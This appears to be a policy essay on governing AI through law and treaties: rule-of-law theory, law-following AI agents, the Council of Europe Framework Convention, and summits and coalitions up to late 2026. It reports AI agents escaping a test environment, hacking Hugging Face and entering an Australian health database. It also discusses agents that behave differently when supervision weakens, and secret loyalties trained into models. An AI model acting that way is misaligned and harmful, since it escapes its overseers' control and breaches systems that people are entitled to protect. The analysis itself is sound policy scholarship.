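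Bingham also requires access to courts, so that people can settle genuine civil disputes without prohibitive cost or excessive delay. A Barbadian depositor may have a strong claim against a Californian company whose agent emptied her account, but she gains nothing by suing if the lawsuit costs more than she lost. Finally, Bingham holds that the rule of law requires a state to respect its international obligations, and he gives the subject a chapter in his later book, *The Rule of Law* (2011). On this view, a government that signed a treaty limiting military AI and then secretly broke it would damage the rule of law at home too.

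Bingham's sub-rule on equality allows the law to treat people differently only where a relevant difference between them justifies it. He criticised a 2001 British statute that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, but not British suspects judged to pose the same threat. By the same reasoning, a law that stopped AI companies from helping agencies to watch citizens, but left foreigners unprotected, would need a better justification than nationality.

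Human rights are the weak point in Bingham's account of the rule of law. He admits that their limits are unclear and settles for the rights that a given society sees as fundamental. That standard may be workable for a British judge, but it is much less useful where the government that runs the surveillance also controls what society can say about its rights.

### Nemitz on law and ethics codes

In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Paul Nemitz (2018) applies constitutional thinking to AI companies. Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, had led its work on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts with Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. These firms already had money to lobby governments and buy promising start-ups, ran the platforms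 on which people argue about elections, held detailed profiles of individuals, and led the work of turning AI research into products. He thinks the danger lies in the combination. The same firms also pay for research, journalism and civil society projects, where one would expect to find their critics.

At the time, companies were financing a good deal of work on AI ethics, and one researcher had counted ten codes of ethics. Nemitz calls this a "move of genius" because it delayed work on legislation while showing the best of intentions. He objects to codes as a substitute for law because no elected body adopts them and nobody can enforce them against an unwilling company. He does not object to ethics that goes beyond what the law requires, and he accepts that a code can suggest what a later law should contain.

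To decide which matters need a law, he used the constitutional principle of essentiality, which requires parliament itself to legislate on anything that affects fundamental rights or is important to the state. He thought lawmakers should first check whether an existing law was enough, as he believed the GDPR was for personal data. But in 2018 no law ensured that people would know when a machine was talking to them about politics, so he wanted one with penalties. The EU later included a broader duty to disclose chatbots in its AI Act. He also proposed that if an act would be illegal for a human, leaving aside questions of intent, it should be illegal for an AI system. Public authorities have to give reasons for their decisions, so he would bar them from using any system whose decisions nobody can explain.

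Nemitz draws his comparisons from building codes and seat belts, where regulation worked, and does not look for cases where it failed. He may also be a little hard on voluntary codes of conduct, since a company that advertises one and ignores it can be liable for misleading its customers. But that liability comes from consumer law, which rather supports his case for binding law.

### How international law reaches a company

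Nemitz was writing about the European Union, whose legislature can impose duties on companies directly. International law has no such legislature. States make treaties, and generally only states owe duties under them, so an AI treaty such as the Framework Convention could bind the United States or Barbados but not OpenAI.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, are the main attempt to deal with this gap. John Ruggie, the scholar who defined multilateralism by its general principles, wrote them. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, using legislation, regulators and courts. Companies have a "responsibility to respect" human rights, which means they should look for the harm their business may do, prevent or reduce it, and report on how they have dealt with it. People who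 suffer harm should have access to a remedy.

Ruggie deliberately chose the word "responsibility" to describe what society expects of companies, and the Guiding Principles expressly create no new obligations in international law. The expectation becomes a legal duty when a state enacts it. France did so in 2017 with a law that requires its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses, including those by their subsidiaries and suppliers. A similar law for AI could require a developer to find out, before selling a face recognition model to a foreign police force, whether the police are likely to use it on protesters.

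All this depends on the company's home state. The Guiding Principles encourage states to regulate what their companies do abroad, but do not generally treat it as a legal requirement. If an American company's AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank and the United States declined to act, Barbados could apply its own law in its own courts, but the company's staff and money would mostly be elsewhere. In 2014 the Human Rights Council set up a working group to draft a binding treaty on business and human rights, but states were still negotiating it more than ten years later.

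Governments that resist such treaties often appeal to sovereignty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to discount this appeal somewhat: a state's liberty is hard to value as highly as a person's, and a state's freedom from human rights law can come at the expense of the people who live there.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Law restrains a government partly because officials can refuse to carry out unlawful orders, a check that AI-enabled coups would remove. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building this refusal into AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. For high-stakes settings, especially government, they want the law to require developers to design agents that rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

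Such an agent would be loyal to its user only within the law. If a minister told it to read an opposition leader's email without a warrant, it would refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

Lawyers have usually suggested making the people behind an agent pay for the damage it does. O'Keefe and colleagues support this, but note that immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of damages is weakest where the danger is greatest. A requirement to design agents to follow the law applies before anyone suffers harm. Current models can read statutes and cases in ordinary language, and a future agent could consult a lawyer when unsure, so programmers would not need to translate law into code, which earlier scholars doubted they could ever do.

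The AI agents would have legal duties of their own, as corporations do. People who act for others already have such duties, so an employee who commits fraud on the boss's instructions has still committed fraud. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues on this point: "agents maintain an independent obligation to follow the law".

The proposal also partly answers Leo's complaint that a few people settle the morality of AI, because the rules would come from legislatures. One reader who commented on an early version, *Law-Following AI 1*, doubted that law added much, because an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. But the minister and the opposition leader have different preferences about the email, and societies have law partly to settle whose preference prevails.

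Governments also cannot count on buyers to demand lawful agents. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could credibly make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that this has not happened. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want governments to verify, before giving an agent public power, that it will obey the law even when told not to.

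A rule that AI agents must obey the law has to specify which law. O'Keefe's early version of the proposal referred to a "defined set" of rules, not every law, so somebody has to define the set. If agents follow the law of the country where they work, a dictator can make almost anything lawful and the agents will refuse almost nothing. Following the law of the country that built them would mean that American-built agents apply American law inside ministries in Nairobi and Jakarta, which is a new concentration of power. International human rights law might serve as a minimum everywhere, though states disagree about what it requires.

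Interpreting the law seems harder still. Government lawyers are often willing to write that whatever the leader wants is legal, so an agent that defers to them will fail when it matters most. If the agent relies on its own reading of the law, the company that trained it is in effect deciding constitutional questions that belong to the courts. A sensible compromise would have the agent refuse clearly illegal orders, and stop and refer doubtful ones to a judge. Careful civil servants do something similar, but an agent that works in seconds would need courts to answer far faster than they do now.

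Laws written for humans may also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many offences depend on intent, which does not transfer easily to machines, and that large numbers of trading agents could learn to get round rules against market manipulation. *The Law-Following AI Framework* raises a more basic doubt about whether developers can make legal compliance last, since an agent might obey the law under testing and break it once supervision weakened. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on law-following AI, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without claiming that they agreed.

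### The charge that law is too slow

The GDPR took four years to negotiate, with nearly 4,000 requests for amendments, while a frontier model can be out of date within a year. Nemitz replies that good law avoids this problem by not naming particular technologies. The GDPR protects any information that can identify a person, so if AI learns to recognise people from behind by their shape and movement, footage of their backs becomes personal data without any amendment to the law. He also recalls that lobbyists attacked the drafts as both too vague and too rigid, which suggests to him that they did not want a law.

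Broadly worded laws can outlast changes in technology, but they make it harder to know in advance what is allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a speed limit with a requirement to drive at a "reasonable" speed. The requirement still applies however cars change, but drivers learn what it means from the police and the courts. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought one could write a history of the rule of law's decline in terms of such vague formulas. Even broad laws can have large gaps. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations.

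Law is probably fast enough for duties that do not depend on technical detail, such as paying for damage or disclosing that a speaker is a machine, but probably too slow to set the tests a new model must pass. A legislature would have to let a regulator update those tests, and courts would have to review how the regulator used that discretion.

### The charge that the powerful write it

Nemitz concedes much of this objection. He accepts that dominant companies are better placed than others to influence what a law contains, and that they can use its costs to hold back new competitors. As a remedy, he proposes only that anyone who takes part in the debate should disclose money or other benefits from interested companies.

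Pettit would go further and give citizens the means to contest laws as well as choose lawmakers. Even a law that lobbyists helped to draft has some advantages over a company's policy, because opponents can challenge it in court and campaign to repeal it. So companies' influence on legislation is a better reason to improve legislation than to let companies set the rules.

That works only for people who share control over the lawmakers. An American statute on AI could pass the tough-luck test at home and still leave Barbadians unprotected. Pettit mostly sets international questions aside, but he notes that peoples, too, should be free from domination by one another and by multinational bodies. National laws alone cannot secure that freedom, so supporters of binding law also need treaties and a forum for negotiating them.

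### Lawful oppression

Slavery in the American South and apartheid in South Africa both had elaborate laws. The philosopher Joseph Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, a virtue that serves good and bad purposes equally well. He thought the law could institute slavery without violating the rule of law. Bernstein, in *Rule of Law*, asks how the rule of law can be even a modest ideal "if legality so easily consorts with injustice".

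Fuller believed that even very bad regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into public, general rules. John Finnis, another legal philosopher, added that a tyrant has no good reason to accept the discipline of ruling through law. Secret police do tend to prefer secrecy, which gives this view some support, but the slave codes and the apartheid statutes were public and detailed, so Fuller described a tendency at most. Bingham responds to this problem by including human rights in the definition of the rule of law. Raz objects that everybody will then add a favourite ideal until the phrase means nothing. Whichever definition they adopt, supporters of binding law over AI have to defend limits on what the law may contain as well as on how governments make and apply it.

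AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because an agent that followed the law without exception would never decline to enforce an unjust one. Apartheid's pass laws, which restricted where Black South Africans could live and travel, needed police officers and clerks to enforce them, and some of those people could choose not to. O'Keefe and colleagues count the ability to enforce public law on a large scale among the benefits of their proposal, and under a decent government it might be one.

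Their proposal requires agents to refuse illegal orders but does not require them to help with everything legal. Developers could therefore train agents to refuse lawful atrocities too. But developers would then decide what counts as an atrocity, and binding law was meant to replace that kind of private moral judgment. Legislators could narrow that judgment by listing in advance the acts no agent may assist, perhaps drawing on human rights treaties, though the governments most likely to commit those acts are the least likely to pass such a law.

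## The case for starting with smaller groups of states

A dialogue among all 193 UN member states may produce nothing firm, and binding law needs governments willing to write it. Supporters of the small-group approach conclude that willing governments should agree on rules now and let others join later. In September 2026, The Hague Insider reported in *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* that Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten wanted a coalition of European countries to move faster on international rules. His government planned talks with like-minded partners during that month's General Assembly meetings.

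### Why a small group might get further

The first argument for smaller groups is that fewer states can veto a draft. Suppose a forum works by consensus, and each state independently has a 1% chance of blocking a draft. A group of 20 would then adopt the draft about 82% of the time, and a group of 193 only about 14% of the time. In practice, states follow their allies, so the gap is probably smaller. A universal forum can also decide by majority, as the UN General Assembly does, but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states the way a treaty does.

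Consensus also weakens drafts, because an agreement that everyone must accept goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will allow. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme. A group that chooses its own members can leave that party out. But strict rules appeal most to states that have little to change. Iceland, for example, has no company that makes frontier models, so promising that its companies will test every such model before release would require no change.

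The group needs something outsiders want in order to influence them, and supporters of this approach mostly point to access to its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies follow European Union rules in other countries too. These companies want to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people, and making one version of a product is often cheaper than making two.

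The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which saved the ozone layer by limiting the chemicals that destroy it. Two dozen states and the European Community signed it in September 1987. Members agreed to stop trading those chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. In 1990 they agreed on a fund to help poorer countries with the costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Every UN member state now belongs. But the United States and Western Europe, which made most of the chemicals, were members from the beginning. A comparable group for AI would include the United States and probably China from the start.

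The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is a less comfortable example of how a small group can widen its reach. About 40 members write its standards, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow them, partly because banks are wary of any country on its public lists. Barbados was on one of those lists from 2020 to 2024. The method works, but small states have to rewrite their banking laws to meet standards that others wrote, which looks much like domination in Pettit's sense.

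Another limit of market access is that it gives a group of states leverage only over what companies sell in its market. This matters more for AI than for refrigerants. A laboratory can train a model and use it for its own research without offering it to anyone in Europe. A company can also choose not to release a model in a market, as Meta did in the EU in 2024 with a model that handles images.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

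On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched the most prominent recent appeal by a group of this kind, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories warn that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to real-world systems without permission.

Reports differ on how many signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted leaders and ministers from 21 countries, plus the European Commission. The official text has 22 names from 20 states and the Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The Finnish-language announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries. The count of 21 dates from the day after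 the launch, so another state may have joined by then, or someone may have counted the Commission as a country.

Ten of the 20 states, including Germany and Spain, are in northern or western Europe. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc.

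The signatories ask companies to write transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. A company could later drop a requirement it set in its own protocol, while governments would need legislation, which the call does not mention. The signatories also ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

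In their boldest request, the signatories ask UN member states to start from existing arrangements and consider a new global body that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability that states agree on in advance, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without human help. The signatories do not explain who would set the thresholds, who would measure models against them, or what the states could do once convened. "Enable verification" is also a weaker commitment than inspection, since a body that only published a common testing method might meet it.

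Even so, 20 governments are now willing to consider more than the UN's advisory body was in 2024. They also want the UN to take over part of the work, so the call starts with a small group of states but is meant to lead to a universal institution.

Seven weeks later, some of the same governments tried again, this time with companies. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November, and the Dutch government's text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies. Five of the states had signed the earlier call, while France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had not been among its first signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies, but the official list seems more reliable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration. Google, Meta, the United States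 and China did not, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also committed to keep mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", which covers models that rules about market access miss. Their promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. They will support it where appropriate, in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could probably keep the promise without changing what it already does.

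Governments and companies jointly promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise adds little in a country whose authorities have set none. Governments also committed to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks teeth. The group has a point, because the declaration sets no shared risk limit at which a developer would have to stop.

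### What the Framework Convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has gone further, at least formally, with its Framework Convention, which it describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and Japan. Companies, civil society groups and academics took part as observers.

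Suppose Norway ratifies the treaty and its welfare agency uses a model to decide who receives a disability benefit. Under Article 14, Norway would have to make sure the agency keeps records of the system, that applicants can learn enough to contest a decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority. Under Article 15, people should also know, as appropriate for the context, when they are dealing with an AI system. Article 16 requires the state to have a process for identifying, assessing and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty itself doesn't ban any uses of AI, but each state must consider whether some need a moratorium or a ban.

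Article 5 bears most directly on concentrated power. It requires each party to try to prevent anyone from using AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges, but each party chooses its own measures. Articles 7 to 12 are similarly broad. They set out principles such as human dignity, transparency, accountability and privacy, which national law has to turn into precise rules.

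Article 3, the part that matters most for AI companies, defines whom the treaty covers. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must address the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". This choice is a compromise with governments, including the American one, that did not want the treaty to cover private companies directly.

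By late October 2026, three parties had made different declarations about this choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. A Californian laboratory that uses an unreleased model only within the United States would seem to fall outside the EU's declaration. The treaty would cover it only if the United States ratified, and the United States could then choose the looser option.

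Exemptions narrow the treaty further. A state does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty also excludes national defence, and research on systems not yet available for use unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Someone who builds a secret loyalty into a model during training, as "AI-Enabled Coups" describes, might therefore be working at a stage the treaty barely covers, and possibly in an agency it does not cover at all.

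Governments will mostly monitor one another's compliance with the treaty. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that. The conference can discuss how to interpret the treaty, recommend changes and help to settle disputes, but it cannot fine anyone or order a state to change its law. Each party must also have an independent domestic oversight body with enough powers and resources to do its work. The treaty does not give individuals a new right to sue in the European Court of Human Rights, though they can still bring cases there under the European Convention on Human Rights.

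The treaty is not yet in force. By late October 2026, it had been signed by the EU, 15 of the Council of Europe's member states, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, 21 signatories in all. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. Alain Berset, the organisation's secretary general, says on his website that five signatories, including at least three member states, must ratify the treaty. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed.

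The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from states that are. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately, which leaves countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Even if four of them ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027. The EU's ratification changed little inside the Union, where the AI Act already applied. This record seriously weakens the claim that small groups act quickly, although the treaty's sponsors did finish a text.

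### The OECD and the G7

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI in May 2019 and updated them in 2024. The principles are not legally binding, and their clearest effect has been on legal definitions of AI. The AI Act and the Framework Convention both define an AI system in nearly the OECD's words, so a company can apply much the same test under each to decide whether its software is covered. In 2024 the OECD also combined its AI work with that of the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had led from 2020. This brought in India, Brazil and Senegal, but not China.

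The OECD is good at collecting comparable information about national policies and AI incidents, but it has no power to inspect a laboratory or block a model. Its members could use it for more. In 1997 they negotiated a binding OECD convention against bribing foreign officials, and they still publicly review one another's enforcement of it. They have not tried anything similar for AI.

The G7 began the Hiroshima process in May 2023, during Japan's presidency. By October, the seven governments had agreed on a code of conduct that asks developers of advanced AI to test their systems, report incidents and protect models from theft, among other things. Since February 2025, companies have been able to use an OECD website to publish their answers to a common questionnaire about how they do this. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

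A regulator in Nairobi can now compare how three rival companies describe their outside testing without searching through each one's blog posts. But the companies decide whether to answer and how much to reveal, and the OECD does not audit what they write. The reports therefore show what companies are prepared to say in public. That has some value, because a company that departs from its own published account will find that harder to justify.

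### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began with a fairly small group of states that included the two leading ones, the United States and China. Both were among the 28 states that signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit*. The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause serious harm and that they should cooperate on the risks. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to define the risks they would consider intolerable.

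At the Paris summit in February 2025, France gave more attention to investment and public benefits, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement. New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China, but its commitments were voluntary and general.

More governments signed over the course of the series, as supporters of the small-group approach hope, but the text did not get stricter. That is roughly what Underdal's law predicts. A group that sets no conditions for joining gives newcomers no reason to accept hard rules, whereas the ozone treaty made outsiders choose between joining and losing trade.

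Summits are useful because they press heads of government and company chiefs to announce something by a fixed date. They also produced the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts whom participants at the Bletchley summit nominated. But each host sets its own agenda, and the series has no permanent staff to follow up on leaders' promises.

### The network of AI safety institutes

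AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models, do the technical work that summits cannot. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists ten states and the EU as supporters, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The UK government said at the time that the institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitor safety incidents. Kenya later joined the network of institutes, but China did not.

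In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model, partly to learn how differences in method affect the results. This matters because if two institutes disagree about whether a model can help someone make a weapon, their governments cannot enforce a common limit. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the Paris signatories want it to help make results comparable and accessible in more regions.

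Meta had published that model for anyone to download, so the institutes did not need its permission, but they do need the developer's permission to test most frontier models. A company can offer an institute early access, limit what the institute's staff see, or refuse, unless national law provides otherwise. The network itself cannot require a test or delay a release. Each institute also works for its own government, which can change the institute's priorities or budget after an election.

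### Rules without the countries that build the models

Critics object that these groups leave out the states that matter most. The United States and China together have more than four fifths of the world's AI compute, and neither has signed the Finnish-Norwegian call or the Paris Declaration. The 20 governments behind the call cannot control which models laboratories in San Francisco or Hangzhou train.

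These states do have some leverage. American companies want German, Canadian and Singaporean customers, and several of those companies signed in Paris when the US government would not. The Netherlands also signed both texts, and no one can make the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. But the Netherlands could hardly use the machines against the United States, because they contain American parts, including a light source that ASML develops in San Diego. The US government has already used that dependence to press the Dutch to restrict sales to China.

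States could also build frontier models jointly. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) describes what it calls AI bridge powers, mid-sized economies that now have to depend on foreign systems or risk falling behind. It proposes that they pool their computing power, energy, talent and data in a multinational partnership. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that this is feasible, and points to more than €20 billion of planned and existing European computing capacity.

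That is a lot of public money, but the world now spends about forty times as much on AI in a year. A partnership might still build a model good enough for hospitals and tax offices, which would reduce their dependence even if it never matched the best American one. It would also give several governments a powerful new system. They might restrain one another or simply share it, but either way their citizens would need the same legal protection as before.

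The United States does join small groups, but for other purposes. In November 2026 it and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, as EconoTimes reported in *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, citing the Financial Times. China launched its own organisation in Shanghai in July. A group that exists to guard against a rival is unlikely to admit that rival, and merging two competing groups gets harder once officials have built careers and budgets around them. No third group can manage a race between the two leading states, because that would need an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

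The better argument for acting without the United States and China is that it prepares for a later agreement that includes them. If a serious accident or an election changed minds in Washington, negotiators could use standards that had already been tested and that companies already followed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement during the United Kingdom's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both countries. Three days after the Paris meeting, his government also issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI security and international governance. There is good reason to prepare in this way, but the preparation protects nobody until the US government changes its position.

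### Who writes the rules that others join

Poorer states have a different fear, that rich countries will write the rules and then invite everyone else to sign. The call does better on this than the G7 could, because Kenya and South Africa were among its first signatories and Sierra Leone signed in Paris. But Kenya and South Africa were the only two of Africa's 54 states on the launch list, which had none from Latin America or the Caribbean, so Mottley's government was absent. The call also invites other leaders to endorse the text rather than help write it.

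Waiting for all 193 governments to agree would not clearly serve poorer states better. While they negotiate, companies keep setting the terms for Barbadian banks by themselves. A rule that German and Canadian regulators impose on a model may protect Barbadians too, if the company sells the same version everywhere. But the company could offer the safer version only where the law requires it, and Barbados would have no standing to object.

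Once the Framework Convention is in force, a state that took no part in the negotiations can join only if it is invited and every existing party agrees. A small state such as Barbados, which has fewer people than many European cities, would then have to run an independent oversight body. The ozone treaty's members created a fund to pay for costs of this kind, but none of the AI groups has yet created one on that scale.

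Money would not give newcomers a say over the rules. Any party to the Framework Convention may propose an amendment, but it takes effect only when all parties accept it. Starting with a small group is meant to avoid vetoes, but the first members would still have one and could use it to preserve the text they wrote.

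## The case against global governance of AI

Opponents of global governance do not think states should write common rules for AI, whether in small groups or in universal forums. The Trump administration argues that each country should govern AI for itself. Some investors and engineers argue that rivalry restrains powerful companies and states better than a regulator would. Others fear that any authority strong enough to restrain every AI developer would itself be dangerously powerful. The same people often make all three arguments, but the arguments can conflict. For example, a government that cared only about sovereignty could license every AI company within its borders, and a believer in competition would object.

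### The argument from sovereignty

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United Nations' summary of the meeting, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity*, adds his warning that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that AI will be used "for tyranny and conquest". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that no other country pushed back in this way. The position was also new for the United States, which under Trump's first administration had endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020.

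Kratsios made the argument most fully in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, in a speech the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that governance has to serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people, and so it must be local". A country with few doctors, say, may reasonably let AI diagnose patients sooner than a country with many, and a single global standard would not suit both. He also argued that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He fears that the world could leave AI's promise unrealised, as he thinks it did with nuclear power for decades. He still wants American law to protect children, workers and intellectual property, with separate rules for each sector.

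Kratsios's position had barely changed when he returned to the Security Council in September 2026, although OpenAI's agents had by then broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (ABC News, 2026, *Tech leaders to UN*). He also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*). The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

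Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, sounded more flexible in June 2026. He said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided how far to take such coordination, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.

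Kratsios argues against joining international bodies because such efforts are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", so a country gains nothing from them or loses too much. But a state that signs an extradition treaty also gives up some freedom of action, and few people think it has stopped governing itself. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice treated the right to make such commitments as part of sovereignty. The objection about self-determination is fairer where a small state has little choice, as when Barbados had to satisfy money-laundering standards that others wrote.

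The claim that governance must be local is strong for rules about using AI but weak for rules about building it. Barbados can decide whether its hospitals may use a model, but it can't decide how a laboratory in California tests one. On the day Kratsios spoke to the Council, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, even though Australian law applied to that database.

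The administration also fears Chinese influence. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The worry is reasonable, given how China uses such technology at home, but it is also a good reason for the United States to take part in setting the standards. CSIS thinks American withdrawal leaves a gap that China appears ready to fill.

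### What the United States offers instead

The United States offers its own technology in place of global rules. Kratsios defines "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available systems for the benefit of one's own people, and he thinks no country can realistically build every part itself. American companies would build data centres in a partner country, which would keep its sensitive data there and adapt models to its languages. "They build it; it's yours", he told the governments in New Delhi. The partner's technology firms could supply part of the package. Several American agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay for it, and Peace Corps volunteers would help them use it.

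The best argument for this offer is that many countries lack equipment and skills more than they lack rules. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. The UN's Global Dialogue has no data centres to provide. A government that wants AI to help teachers next year might reasonably prefer taking an American loan to joining talks in Geneva, though it could do both.

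Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want secure supplies for AI, is the diplomatic side of the offer. Seven countries launched it in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories agree to reduce "excessive dependencies", work together on minerals, energy, chips and models, and cooperate in protecting sensitive technology. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology, which is much weaker than promising to supply it.

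At the group's second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. It favours light regulation, wider access to computing power and joint exports of AI systems (Middle East AI News, 2026, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*). Helberg told the summit that the real measure of sovereignty in the AI age is "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs" (Prokerala, 2026, *US rejects global AI governance*). But sovereignty usually means having the final say over what happens in one's territory, and a country can contribute to many breakthroughs without having that.

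Bean defends Pax Silica in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but acknowledges that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and point out that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. The complaint that it is non-binding is awkward for Kratsios, who dismisses other international efforts as symbolic. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) mentions a different worry, that members would become a club able to cut outsiders off from parts of the chip supply chain. A country that joined for security might then have helped to build the kind of power over others that it feared.

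Members face the same danger from Washington. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). During those weeks, G7 leaders were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models (techpartner.news, 2026, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). Countries in such a scheme would depend for their access on whoever decides which partners to trust.

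A hospital with its own data centre would still have lost both models if it reached them through the developer's service, but it would have kept a model whose files it held and could run by itself. Kratsios's offer includes open-source models, so parts of it may give buyers real control. The most informative test would be a serious quarrel between Washington and a partner. If the partner kept its models and could still buy chips and get security updates, the offer would look much better than its critics allow. The argument from sovereignty would be much weaker if Washington used the systems to win the quarrel, or if more agents crossed borders as one did in Australia.

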